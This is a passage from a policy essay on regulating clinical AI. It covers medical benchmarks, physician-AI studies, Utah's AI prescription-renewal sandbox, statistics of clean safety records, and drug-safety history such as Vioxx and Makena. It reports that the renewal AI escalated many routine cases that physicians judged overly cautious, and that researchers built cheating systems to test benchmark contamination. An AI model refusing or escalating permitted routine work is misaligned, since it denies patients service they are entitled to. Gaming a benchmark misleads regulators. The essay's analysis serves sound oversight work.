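A benchmark does let a regulator compare many systems on the same cases before any patient is at risk, but even the ranking depends on the test. The clinical tools did better than the general-purpose models on NOHARM, but EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* describes a study in *Nature Medicine* with the opposite result. On realistic healthcare conversations, GPT scored 88.0%, while the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate scored 62.6% and 61.3%. The two studies used different tasks and did not test all the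 same products, so both results may be correct.

Companies have been less careful with the rankings, advertising them even though the researchers had found no statistically significant difference between the clinical tools in their rates of severe harm. Mullie (2026), in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI*, promoted his employer's ranking on NOHARM, while the rival company AMBOSS advertised "ranking first in an independent safety benchmark".

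A score with commercial value also gives developers a reason to train on the test. To guard against this, the researchers published 30% of the cases and kept 70% private. They then built two systems that cheated, one with the published answers in its instructions and one trained on them. Both did almost perfectly on the published cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the systems being evaluated showed this gap. Any regulator who relies on a benchmark would need a similar private set and would have to replace the cases as they leaked.

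### Doctors with and without AI

The NOHARM researchers also ran a randomised study of 101 generalist physicians in the United States. It was a crossover study, meaning that each physician worked under every condition and so served as his or her own comparator. Each wrote management plans for six cases, two in each of three arms:

- Conventional resources: internet searches and medical reference works, but no AI tools.
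- AI-assisted: a chat window connected to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that the researchers chose in April 2026.
- Any resource: whatever the physician wanted to use, including commercial clinical AI.

The researchers scored the physicians' 606 plans in the same way as the AI systems' advice. Physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, but they often left out appropriate actions that the AI had suggested, and their plans still scored lower than those of many AI systems working alone. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or the AI's.

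This casts doubt on requiring a human to review AI advice, because that requirement rests on the assumption that review makes the advice safer. The physicians did better with the AI than without it, but they lost some of its benefit. Most severe errors are omissions, which a reviewer who only removes bad recommendations would not correct. A better rule might require the reviewer to look for missing actions too, and to give a reason for rejecting any recommendation whose omission could cause severe harm.

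The study does not justify dropping human review. The physicians wrote their own plans and could consult a chatbot, rather than checking a finished AI plan. When they used the chatbot, they sent it fewer than two messages per case on average. If they had started from a complete draft, they might have kept more of its suggestions but also accepted more of its mistakes. Some probably left out routine steps they would have taken with a real patient. A doctor in a clinic can also examine the patient, and remains responsible if something goes wrong. For a regulator, the study is good evidence that human review is not a safeguard in itself, but weaker evidence about how much protection any particular kind of review provides.

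### A diagnostic chatbot in a clinic

Brodeur and colleagues studied how real patients used an AI called AMIE. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent care appointments described their symptoms to AMIE in a text chat up to five days before the visit. AMIE asked questions and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the conversation and a summary. A physician watched every chat live and was to stop it if anyone was at immediate risk of harm, if AMIE caused significant distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop.

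The supervisors did not stop any of the chats, but they spoke up three times: to rule out a possible emergency, to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation had not yet happened. They also talked to every patient afterwards and corrected any errors they had noticed. The study therefore measures the safety of AMIE together with a supervising physician, a combination that costs much more than AMIE alone.

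Zero stops in 100 chats is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, the usual 95% confidence limit. At a 3% rate, 100 chats would still pass without a stop about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 chats without a stop. The researchers switched AMIE to a faster model after 50 chats because the first was too slow, so the limit for either version alone is about 6%.

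The patients were also a fairly low-risk group. The clinic had already judged that none of them needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone without a laptop or desktop computer. The study could not show whether AMIE would recognise a heart attack and send the patient to hospital, which may be the most important thing for such a chatbot to get right.

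AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, but its first choice matched that diagnosis in only 56%. The final diagnosis came from the patient's records eight weeks later. No diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases analysed, so the scores partly measure agreement with the treating doctor. Live pilots that report how often physicians agree with an AI have the same problem.

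Physicians who did not know which plans came from AMIE rated its diagnoses and the safety of its treatment plans about as highly as those of the clinic's doctors. The doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective. The doctors had an advantage because they could examine patients and read their records. Many had also read AMIE's summary, so the study did not compare AMIE with doctors working without AI.

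A regulator can learn from a study like this whether patients can use the product, whether it fits into a clinic's work, and whether serious problems are common. The study cannot detect rare harms, and because it had no control group, it cannot show whether the patients ended up healthier than they would have been without AMIE.

### Harm scores from panels of AI models

Physicians' time is expensive, so researchers increasingly use AI models to score answers instead. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, who work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had a small model answer questions from three medical question sets. Five models, including the one that had written the answers, then scored each of the 2,849 answers for seven kinds of harm. An answer counted as "critical" if its median score for any kind of harm was at least 0.4. The share of critical answers was 13.4% for questions modelled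 on the US medical licensing exam, 9.0% for those based on Indian entrance exams, and 2.9% for those based on research abstracts.

The judges agreed poorly. The correlation between any two judges' scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.53, where 1 would mean that their scores rose and fell together perfectly. The strictest judge's average score was more than twice that of the most lenient, which was the model judging its own answers. Taking the median keeps one unusual judge from deciding the result, but it doesn't help when most of the judges make the same mistake.

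No physician checked the verdicts. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa acknowledge that their own example of a critical answer may be a false alarm. The judges' instructions also described scores of up to 0.5 as minor concerns, although 0.4 was enough to make an answer critical. A regulator should therefore not treat the 13.4% figure as an estimate of how many answers were unsafe.

Larger models have similar problems. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models the scoring instructions that physicians had used. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini agreed with the physicians 68% of the time, about as often as the physicians agreed with each other, while GPT-5 agreed 30% of the time and Claude 28%. The models ranked differently on other tasks, and none matched the physicians on all five tasks. Training on physicians' scores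 from just two cases raised a smaller model's agreement on the diagnostic set from 46% to 61%.

In research cited by *AI Consilium* (2026), combining several AI models' verdicts only slightly improved their agreement with clinicians. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians when scoring the same 50 answers.

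*PatientAgentBench* (2026) is more encouraging. Its panel of models came within one point of clinicians' scores in 79% to 93% of ratings, depending on the quality being rated. When the panel differed from clinicians, it tended to be stricter. Clinicians came within one point of one another in 63% to 93% of ratings. But a one-point margin is generous, and the panel agreed with clinicians least on clinical safety, the rating a regulator would care about most.

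Omissions may be especially hard for AI judges to detect, because a judge has to know what a good answer would have contained. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a model can assess the completeness of a medical answer as well as a skilled clinician can. NOHARM also uses AI to score the plans, but it avoids much of this difficulty because the AI only has to match each plan to a list of actions that physicians have already rated. On that narrower task, its AI judges agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other.

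A regulator could still use an unguided panel to decide which of many thousands of answers physicians should read first. The physicians would also need to read a random sample of the answers the panel passed, to estimate how many harmful ones it missed.

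## Releasing a product in stages

Tests before release cannot show how often a product will injure people in ordinary use. A regulator can find out with less risk by first letting a few people use the product under close supervision, then letting more people use it under lighter supervision if nothing goes wrong. Manski's proposal to allow limited sales of a drug during long trials was a version of this.

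Staged release protects people well against common harms because few people use the product at first. If a product seriously harms 1% of its users, releasing it to 100,000 people at once injures about 1,000 of them, while a first stage of 250 people injures two or three. Staged release protects poorly against rare harms, since a harm that affects 1 user in 10,000 will probably not appear among 250 people.

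### The phases of a drug trial

Drug companies have tested medicines in stages for decades. A US company that wants to give a new drug to people must first send the FDA its plan and its laboratory and animal data, then wait 30 days, during which the FDA can stop the trial. Testing usually has three phases before approval:

1. Phase 1: 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can find a safe dose.
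2. Phase 2: up to several hundred patients take it, and researchers look for side effects and early signs that it works.
3. Phase 3: roughly 300 to 3,000 patients take part in trials that usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment.

The FDA estimates that about 70% of drugs pass Phase 1, 33% of those pass Phase 2, and 25% to 30% of the remainder pass Phase 3. About 6 in 100 pass all three, and most of the others fail before more than a few hundred people have taken them.

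A small first group is a safeguard only if researchers see how one person reacts before they treat the next. In March 2006, researchers in London gave a new antibody, TGN1412, to six healthy men about ten minutes apart. All six became critically ill within a day but survived. If the researchers had waited a day after the first dose, they would have injured one man instead of six. European regulators later advised companies to space out the first doses of risky drugs.

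Phase 3 is large partly because a drug can do what its makers expected and still harm patients. In the 1980s, doctors gave flecainide and a similar drug, encainide, to people who had survived a heart attack, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats that often precede sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared the two drugs with a placebo in 1,498 patients. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but 63 of the patients who took them died, compared with 26 on the placebo.

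### Utah's regulatory sandbox

A regulatory sandbox temporarily waives some rules for a named company, which accepts limits and reporting requirements in return. In 2024, Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to run a sandbox for AI in any industry. The office says it aims to gather data on the real effects of AI before the state makes permanent policy, and it stresses that a sandbox agreement is not an endorsement.

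Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions, runs the best-known pilot. Its terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 even though its title includes the word "draft". The state agrees not to enforce its ban on unlicensed practice against the AI for these renewals. It also waives some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. A licensed professional can be the named prescriber without ever dealing with the patient, and the state will not discipline them for that alone.

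Federal law, privacy law and patients' right to sue still apply. Doctronic must report to the state every month, and either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason. The agreement lasts 12 months, and the state can extend it once by up to another 12.

The state has been less neutral in public than in the contract. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) includes praise for the project from the department's head, a state senator and both of Doctronic's founders. Officials who have praised a product may find it harder to stop later.

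### How Doctronic renews a prescription

The list attached to the agreement has 192 medicines, including contraceptives, vitamins, and drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new treatment or change a dose. The pilot excludes injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics, and controlled substances such as opioids and stimulants.

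According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a renewal costs the patient $4. The patient proves his or her identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or label. The AI compares this with Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. It must pass the request to a physician if:

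- Surescripts has a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule
- the case is complex or falls outside clinical guidelines
- the information conflicts
- the patient's condition suggests a complication related to the medicine
- the patient or the pharmacist asks for a physician.

Pharmacists can see which renewals came from the AI. Supervision by Doctronic's physicians becomes lighter over three phases:

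| Phase | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes the 250 as the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and Nonalgorithmic gives a similar account, but the signed agreement refers to the first 250 patients in total. The director of the AI office can amend the plan in writing, but unless he has done so, the 250 means patients in total.

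The difference matters because the list has nine classes of drug. A rule of 250 per class would require at least 2,250 reviews before the AI could work alone on every class. Under the actual rule, 250 patients spread evenly would be about 28 per class, and physicians might see hardly any patients on a less common drug before the AI began renewing it unsupervised.

Another weakness is that the agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but not what results it must reach before the next phase starts. In a Phase 3 drug trial, researchers normally fix the criterion for success in advance, so that nobody can choose a convenient one after seeing the results. Utah officials have promised that the AI must show consistent safety before it moves on, which leaves them to decide afterwards what counts as consistent.

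### Results from the pilot

In May 2026, Utah published results for the first five months, all from Phase One. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, for reasons such as the patient needing new laboratory tests. The first physician accepted 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. A second physician then reviewed those, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two physicians accepted 97% of the recommended renewals. Physicians considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

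For every 100 requests, these percentages imply the following:

| AI's decision | Physicians' judgement | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician accepted | 65.5 |
| Renew | First wanted more information, second accepted | 4.3 |
| Renew | Neither accepted | 2.2 |
| Escalate | Escalation was appropriate | 19.3 |
| Escalate | Escalation was overly cautious | 8.7 |

The first physician thus agreed with the AI on about 85% of requests. Doctronic publicly reports 97% agreement, but that figure leaves out the escalations and counts a renewal as agreed if either physician accepted it. The second physician saw only renewals that the first had questioned, so that review could only turn disagreement into agreement.

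The AI made about four unnecessary escalations for every renewal that neither physician accepted. The state called this caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. That change would probably lower the 8.7 figure for unnecessary escalations but could raise the 2.2 figure for renewals neither physician accepted, and physicians would not yet have checked the altered system. A sensible rule would require restarting at least part of Phase One after any substantial change.

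If the AI later handles 10,000 requests a year and performs as it did in these five months, it would issue about 216 renewals that neither physician would have accepted. Reviewing 5–10% of renewals would uncover only about 11 to 22 of them, and by then the patients could already have received the medicine. The state can use sampling to see whether the error rate is rising, but sampling protects few individual patients.

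All the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who had an interest in the pilot's success and judged each case on information the AI had collected. In March, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) criticised the state for having no plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since begun one that, according to Nonalgorithmic, relies on ten volunteer clinicians. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) covered the state's announcement of new pilots and outside evaluators in October.

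The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained later data, which the radio station KUER published in October. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter. This may not contradict the earlier figure of 72%, since a request can end before the AI makes a recommendation, for instance if it cannot read the label. But it suggests that the service saves less work than one would expect from the 72%.

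Two physicians both disagreed with the AI on safety grounds in 13 of the renewals they reviewed. How worrying this is depends on how many they reviewed. Thirteen would be about 0.6% of all requests but more than 2% of the renewals the AI completed. The latter would be close to the company's rate of 3% for renewals that neither physician accepted.

The pilot has so far produced little evidence of benefit. An update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, about three months after the launch, reported anecdotes about convenience and round-the-clock access but no robust data. The state had scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases. The pilot also has no comparison group, so even if patients take their medicines more regularly, the state will find it hard to tell whether the AI was responsible. People who seek out a renewal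 service may already be more diligent.

### What a clean record proves

Doctronic reports no adverse events. How reassuring that is depends on the number of cases. If each case has the same independent probability p of serious harm, the chance of seeing no harm in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit, which was about 3% for AMIE's 100 chats, is the value of p for which this chance is only 5%:

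(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When n is large, the solution is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 250 cases without serious harm, the true rate could therefore be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%. That would be 12 seriously harmed patients in every 1,000, which is too many for a routine renewal.

| Cases without serious harm | 95% upper limit on the rate | Chance of seeing no harm if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
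|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 55% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 29% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Almost zero |

Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases. Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, so at that pace it would need more than 37 years. The agreement allows at most two years. Even if the AI had completed all 2,317 requests in those nine months, two years at that pace would produce only about 6,200 cases, enough to show that the rate is below about 1 in 2,000.

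The same calculation applies to Nolla Health, whose app began issuing initial prescriptions for acne in Utah in autumn 2026. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes alone and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a sample each week. If no harm were found, the upper limit on the rate of harm would be 3% from the first stage alone, 0.6% from the second alone, and 0.5% from the two combined.

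These numbers are less alarming for Nolla than for Doctronic. Nolla prescribes only creams and similar treatments and does not cover severe acne, while Doctronic's list includes blood thinners, and wrongly renewing one can be fatal. A regulator can reasonably accept weaker evidence where the worst plausible harm is mild.

The 3/n rule also relies on the favourable assumptions that someone would notice every harm and that later patients resemble the first ones. But patients may not connect an illness with a renewal months earlier. A Phase One with no observed harms also tests the AI together with a physician who can stop its mistakes, as in the AMIE study, so it gives no direct upper limit on the harm rate of the AI alone. The number of renewals the physicians would have stopped is a better measure of the AI's safety on its own.

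If one serious harm occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.9% for 250 cases. Officials would then have to decide whether to stop the pilot, and their decision would be fairer if they had agreed on a threshold beforehand.

Many patients on these drugs also come to harm under ordinary care, so the state needs to compare rates of harm with and without the AI. Suppose 2% of patients on a blood thinner bleed seriously in a year when doctors renew their prescriptions, and 3% do when the AI does. A trial would need about 3,800 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. No stage of either pilot is close to that size for any single drug.

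### The medical board's objection

Utah's medical licensing board learned of Doctronic's agreement only after the service had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that a professional must reassess the patient at every renewal, because the dose may need changing or a new drug may interact with the old one. Without reassessment, patients might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, made a similar argument in May.

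The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the board's role is advisory. The department invited the board to review the data and future proposals, and the two later formed a joint working group.

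The reply was a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, since the AI could not yet send a prescription to a pharmacy without a physician's approval. But it did not adequately address the board's main objection, about what would happen once that approval was no longer required.

The state came closer to answering that in May. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether Doctronic should have to check a patient's medical record before renewing a prescription. Surescripts lists the medicines a patient has collected, but not blood tests, blood pressure or a doctor's notes. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, whom Nonalgorithmic quotes, pointed out that a system's rules cannot escalate a case based on data it does not have.

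The memo set out three options. The first would require Doctronic to obtain the record or hold a free video appointment with the patient. The second would require it to offer both but let patients decline, and the third would change nothing. The AI office chose the second. It argued that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and that a strict requirement would shut some of them out. It also noted that doctors often approve renewals in batches with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already give a patient an emergency refill without a prescriber's approval.

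The comparison with ordinary practice is fair up to a point. Going without medicine is dangerous too, and the memo cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicines contributes to 125,000 American deaths a year. But a pharmacist's emergency refill is a stopgap, whereas Doctronic serves people with chronic conditions, and the memo concedes that missing information matters most for them. The argument about access is also weaker than it looks, because a patient with no doctor could have met the strict requirement by accepting the free appointment. The rule would have excluded mainly people who refused one.

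The office's other main reason was that the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose dose doctors adjust using blood tests. The same memo proposes requiring recent blood tests for the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone and for three drugs that prevent clots. For those three, the AI would also have to ask about signs of bleeding before each renewal, and the patient would have to see a physician after about 90 days.

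The memo also proposes removing flecainide, the drug that increased deaths in the 1980s trial, from the list. Doctors still prescribe it for some heart rhythm disorders, but it is dangerous for patients with certain other heart conditions, which a pharmacy record may not show. Members of the medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised concerns about these drugs after the launch. The medical board's members could have done so before any patient used the service, which supports the board's complaint about being left out.

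### Federal device law

Utah can waive its own laws but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor who spoke to ASCO AI in Oncology about Nolla, asked whether such an AI is a medical device, whether it therefore needed the FDA's permission before the pilot began, and whether federal law lets anyone but a licensed human prescribe. The same questions apply to Doctronic. The exemption for clinical decision support does not seem to apply to either company's AI, because it covers only software for health professionals.

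The agreement with Doctronic leaves this risk with the company, which must obtain any federal permission it needs. The Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. That lets the pilots continue but does not settle the law. The FDA could change its position, and a court might have to answer Gerke's questions if an injured patient sued. Meanwhile, Utah's review is in practice the only official check before these products reach patients. The state designed that review to test a product on a few hundred people, not to replace the FDA's evaluation.

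### Utah's draft bill

On 24 November 2026, the AI office published draft legislation for the 2027 session and asked for comments. The draft divides clinical AI into three classes, which Nonalgorithmic summarises:

1. An assistive system suggests a diagnosis or drafts a note, but takes no clinical action until a licensed professional decides to.
2. A directive system acts before a professional reviews the action, under an approved written protocol.
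3. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review.

Companies could operate the second and third classes only under a sandbox agreement. Review is meaningful if a licensed professional evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches the patient, and has the authority to change or reject it. The draft rules out five substitutes:

- checking only a sample of outputs
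- reviewing an output once the patient already has it
- making sure of nothing more than that the system ran or that someone filled in the form
- letting the output go ahead unless the professional stops it
- giving the professional too many outputs, too little time or too little information to judge each one.

By this definition, Doctronic's Phase One would probably count as assistive if the physicians had enough time and information. Its later phases would not, because physicians would check renewals only afterwards or only in samples. The definition is stricter than the usual promise of a "human in the loop", and its fifth exclusion addresses a common way for review to become a formality. The definition does not guarantee good review, because physicians may still ignore useful AI suggestions, as they did in the study.

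The draft seems to offer no permanent approval for autonomous systems that do well in the sandbox. They would still need a temporary agreement, whereas a drug that passes Phase 3 can be approved permanently. Legislators would eventually have to create a permanent licence or return the company to full review. Until then, companies have less reason to pay for the large studies that could show whether their systems are safe.

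#### Who is liable

The pilot also exposed a problem with liability. Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, the law professor who had criticised the lack of independent evaluation, said courts had not yet decided whether a company like Doctronic has the same responsibility. Doctronic has malpractice insurance, but its terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The May memo proposed deleting the denial and lifting the cap for renewals. The *JAMA Internal Medicine* article, published at the end of August, still described terms that capped damages and required patients to arbitrate.

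Under the draft bill, no sandbox agreement could waive malpractice liability. Anyone who controls a system that acts before review would count as a healthcare provider and could be sued like one. This includes the developer and anyone with the practical ability to configure the system or turn it off, which might include a hospital. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of them without having to work out which of them made the mistake.

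A clinician who acts on a wrong AI output would have more protection, because the law would presume that the clinician met the standard of care unless a reasonable professional would have caught the error. This could ease the pressure on doctors to follow the software. But juries would still decide what was reasonable, and the mock jurors who judged a missed brain bleed were strongly influenced by the AI's output. The presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer, who choose and monitor the system and so can do more than an individual doctor to prevent repeated errors.

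## Monitoring a product after release and revising its rules

Some harms appear only after a product goes on sale, because they are rare, slow to develop, or fall on people who did not take part in the trials. About 4% of new drugs eventually leave the market because of serious adverse effects that trials missed, as Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) note in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*.

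A trial of 3,000 people is too small to rule out a harm that affects 1 in 10,000, and a six-month trial cannot detect one that takes a year and a half to develop. Trials can also miss harms to people they exclude. A 1999 trial found that the heart drug spironolactone reduced deaths from severe heart failure, but the researchers had excluded patients with badly damaged kidneys, who are most at risk of a dangerous build-up of potassium. Doctors in Ontario then prescribed the drug widely. Among older heart failure patients there, hospital admissions for high potassium rose from 2.4 per 1,000 in 1994 to 11 per 1,000 in 2001.

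### Vioxx

The FDA approved the painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, in May 1999. Its main attraction was that it seemed to damage the stomach less than older painkillers. Merck tested this in a trial called VIGOR, which *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* describes. The trial's 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or naproxen, an older drug. Rofecoxib roughly halved serious stomach and bowel problems. But *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen. The FDA received these results in June 2000, 13 months after approval.

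VIGOR compared rofecoxib with naproxen rather than a placebo, so rofecoxib might have caused heart attacks or naproxen might have prevented them. The trial's researchers favoured the second explanation. To account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks. Aspirin, which doctors prescribe for this purpose, prevents perhaps a quarter to a third. The explanation was therefore weak, though the trial recorded only about two dozen heart attacks, too few to measure the effect precisely.

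Scientists urged the FDA to ask for further trials. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, the agency prepared two reports on the possible heart risks in February 2001 but required only precautions on the label. The new warnings appeared in April 2002, 22 months after the VIGOR results arrived.

The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial Merck was running to test whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. This trial did have a placebo group. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that, among the trial's 2,586 patients, 46 on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on placebo. That is about 16 extra events per 1,000 patients, and the difference became clear only after 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

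More than 80 million people had taken the drug by then. Moslemzadeh and colleagues multiply this number by the 16 extra events per 1,000 to suggest up to 1.3 million additional heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. That is probably far too high, since many of these people took the drug for a few weeks, while the trial's patients took it every day for much longer. A team led by FDA scientist David Graham estimated 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

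The law caused part of the delay. Merck had to prove that its drug was safe before approval, but afterwards the FDA had few ways to make the company answer new questions about safety. The agency could not order a trial of an ordinary approved drug, and it had to negotiate the wording of the label with the company. Its main alternative was to start proceedings to take the drug off the market, which would have been hard to justify on a disputed result.

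Since the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, the FDA has been able to order a drug's maker to study a possible serious risk and change the label, and to fine a maker that refuses. It can also make sales conditional on safeguards such as training for prescribers. It may demand a new clinical trial only if cheaper methods, such as searching health records, would not be enough. With these powers, the FDA could have changed the Vioxx label sooner and ordered a placebo-controlled trial in 2000. Patients would still have had to wait at least 18 months for the result, because the harm took that long to emerge.

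### Voluntary reports and searches of health records

Regulators have traditionally relied on doctors, patients and companies to report suspected side effects. These reports can arrive quickly and reveal a danger nobody was looking for. They work best when the illness is rare and distinctive, like the limb defects that thalidomide caused. A doctor whose 70-year-old patient has a heart attack seldom suspects a painkiller, so reporting works badly for common illnesses like this.

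The larger problem is that reports don't show how many people took the drug. Suppose a million people take a painkiller, 10,000 of them would have had a heart attack anyway, and the drug causes 5,000 more. If doctors report 1% of heart attacks, the regulator receives 150 reports. A harmless drug with 1.5 million users would produce the same number. The regulator cannot tell the two drugs apart without knowing how many people took each one, how many heart attacks to expect among them, and what share doctors reported. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of serious reactions go unreported.

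An active search of health records supplies the missing figures, because the records include people who took the drug and stayed well. Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British family doctors' records to find out how early such a search could have revealed the danger of rofecoxib. They identified 3,218 users of the drug who had a first heart attack, stroke or diagnosis of heart failure, and analysed these cases in two ways.

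In the nested case–control analysis, they compared each of these patients with up to four other rofecoxib users of the same sex, a similar age and the same medical practice. Current use was associated with an 18% higher risk than past use. In the case-crossover analysis, they compared each patient's prescriptions just before the event with the same patient's prescriptions in earlier periods. Patients had a current prescription in 42% of the three-month periods just before the event, but in only 29% of earlier periods. They estimated an 83% increase in risk from this comparison, which removes the effect of anything about a person that stays the same.

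The researchers then repeated both analyses using only the first year of data, then the first two years, and so on. The case-crossover analysis would have detected the danger after two years and the case–control analysis after three.

The two-year result needs some caution. Use of a new drug grows quickly, so a patient is more likely to be taking it this month than nine months ago, which can make even a harmless drug look dangerous in a case-crossover study. But a Danish study cited by Moslemzadeh and colleagues used a method that corrects for such trends, and found that the link with heart attacks could have been visible after 18 months. Patadia and colleagues searched seven European databases and found the link four years earlier than it appeared in voluntary reports.

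All these researchers knew which drug and which illness to look for. A regulator without that knowledge would test thousands of combinations of drug and illness. If 1,000 harmless combinations each had a 2.5% chance of looking dangerous, there would be about 25 false alarms, and somebody would have to investigate each one.

VIGOR's results had also raised concern before any of these searches could have. A search would have been most useful as an independent check on those results, because it could compare patients with their own earlier records instead of with patients taking naproxen. The 2007 law made this kind of checking routine by requiring the FDA to build a system, now called Sentinel, that could search the data of 100 million patients by 2012.

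### Accelerated approval and Makena

Regulators sometimes approve a drug on the understanding that better evidence will follow. The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992, when people with AIDS were dying while trials continued. A drug for a serious disease can qualify if it has an effect, such as shrinking a tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients benefit. The method is risky because such predictions can fail, as they did for some drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths.

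In February 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. In a trial of 463 women, 37% of those who received the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those who received a placebo. The FDA accepted the lower rate of early births as a sign that babies would be healthier, though the trial was too small to show that directly.

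The confirmatory trial, which enrolled 1,708 women and reported in 2019, found no benefit. About 11.0% of women on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo. In the Makena group, 5.6% of the babies died or had serious complications, compared with 5.0% in the placebo group.

Makena stayed on sale for another four years. The FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal in October 2019. The FDA proposed withdrawal a year later, and the company requested a hearing, which took place in October 2022. The advisers then voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal, and the FDA withdrew approval in April 2023.

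Most women in the second trial lived outside the United States and had a much lower risk of early birth than those in the first, so the company argued that the drug might still help American women at high risk. But the FDA found no group in the second trial that clearly benefited. Meanwhile, women were accepting injections that could cause pain, depression and blood clots for a benefit that had not been shown in the larger trial.

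In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, required companies to report progress every 180 days, and gave the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug. The first change would not have helped with Makena, whose confirmatory trial began in 2009, before approval. The faster withdrawal procedure would have helped more. The trial took nine years, partly because American women could get the drug from their doctors and had little reason to risk a placebo. Approving a drug can thus make its confirmatory trial harder to complete.

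The European Union deals with the same problem by limiting its conditional approvals to one year and requiring companies to apply for renewal. Regulators can still renew a weak approval year after year, but a company gains less from delay when its permission ends unless it is renewed.

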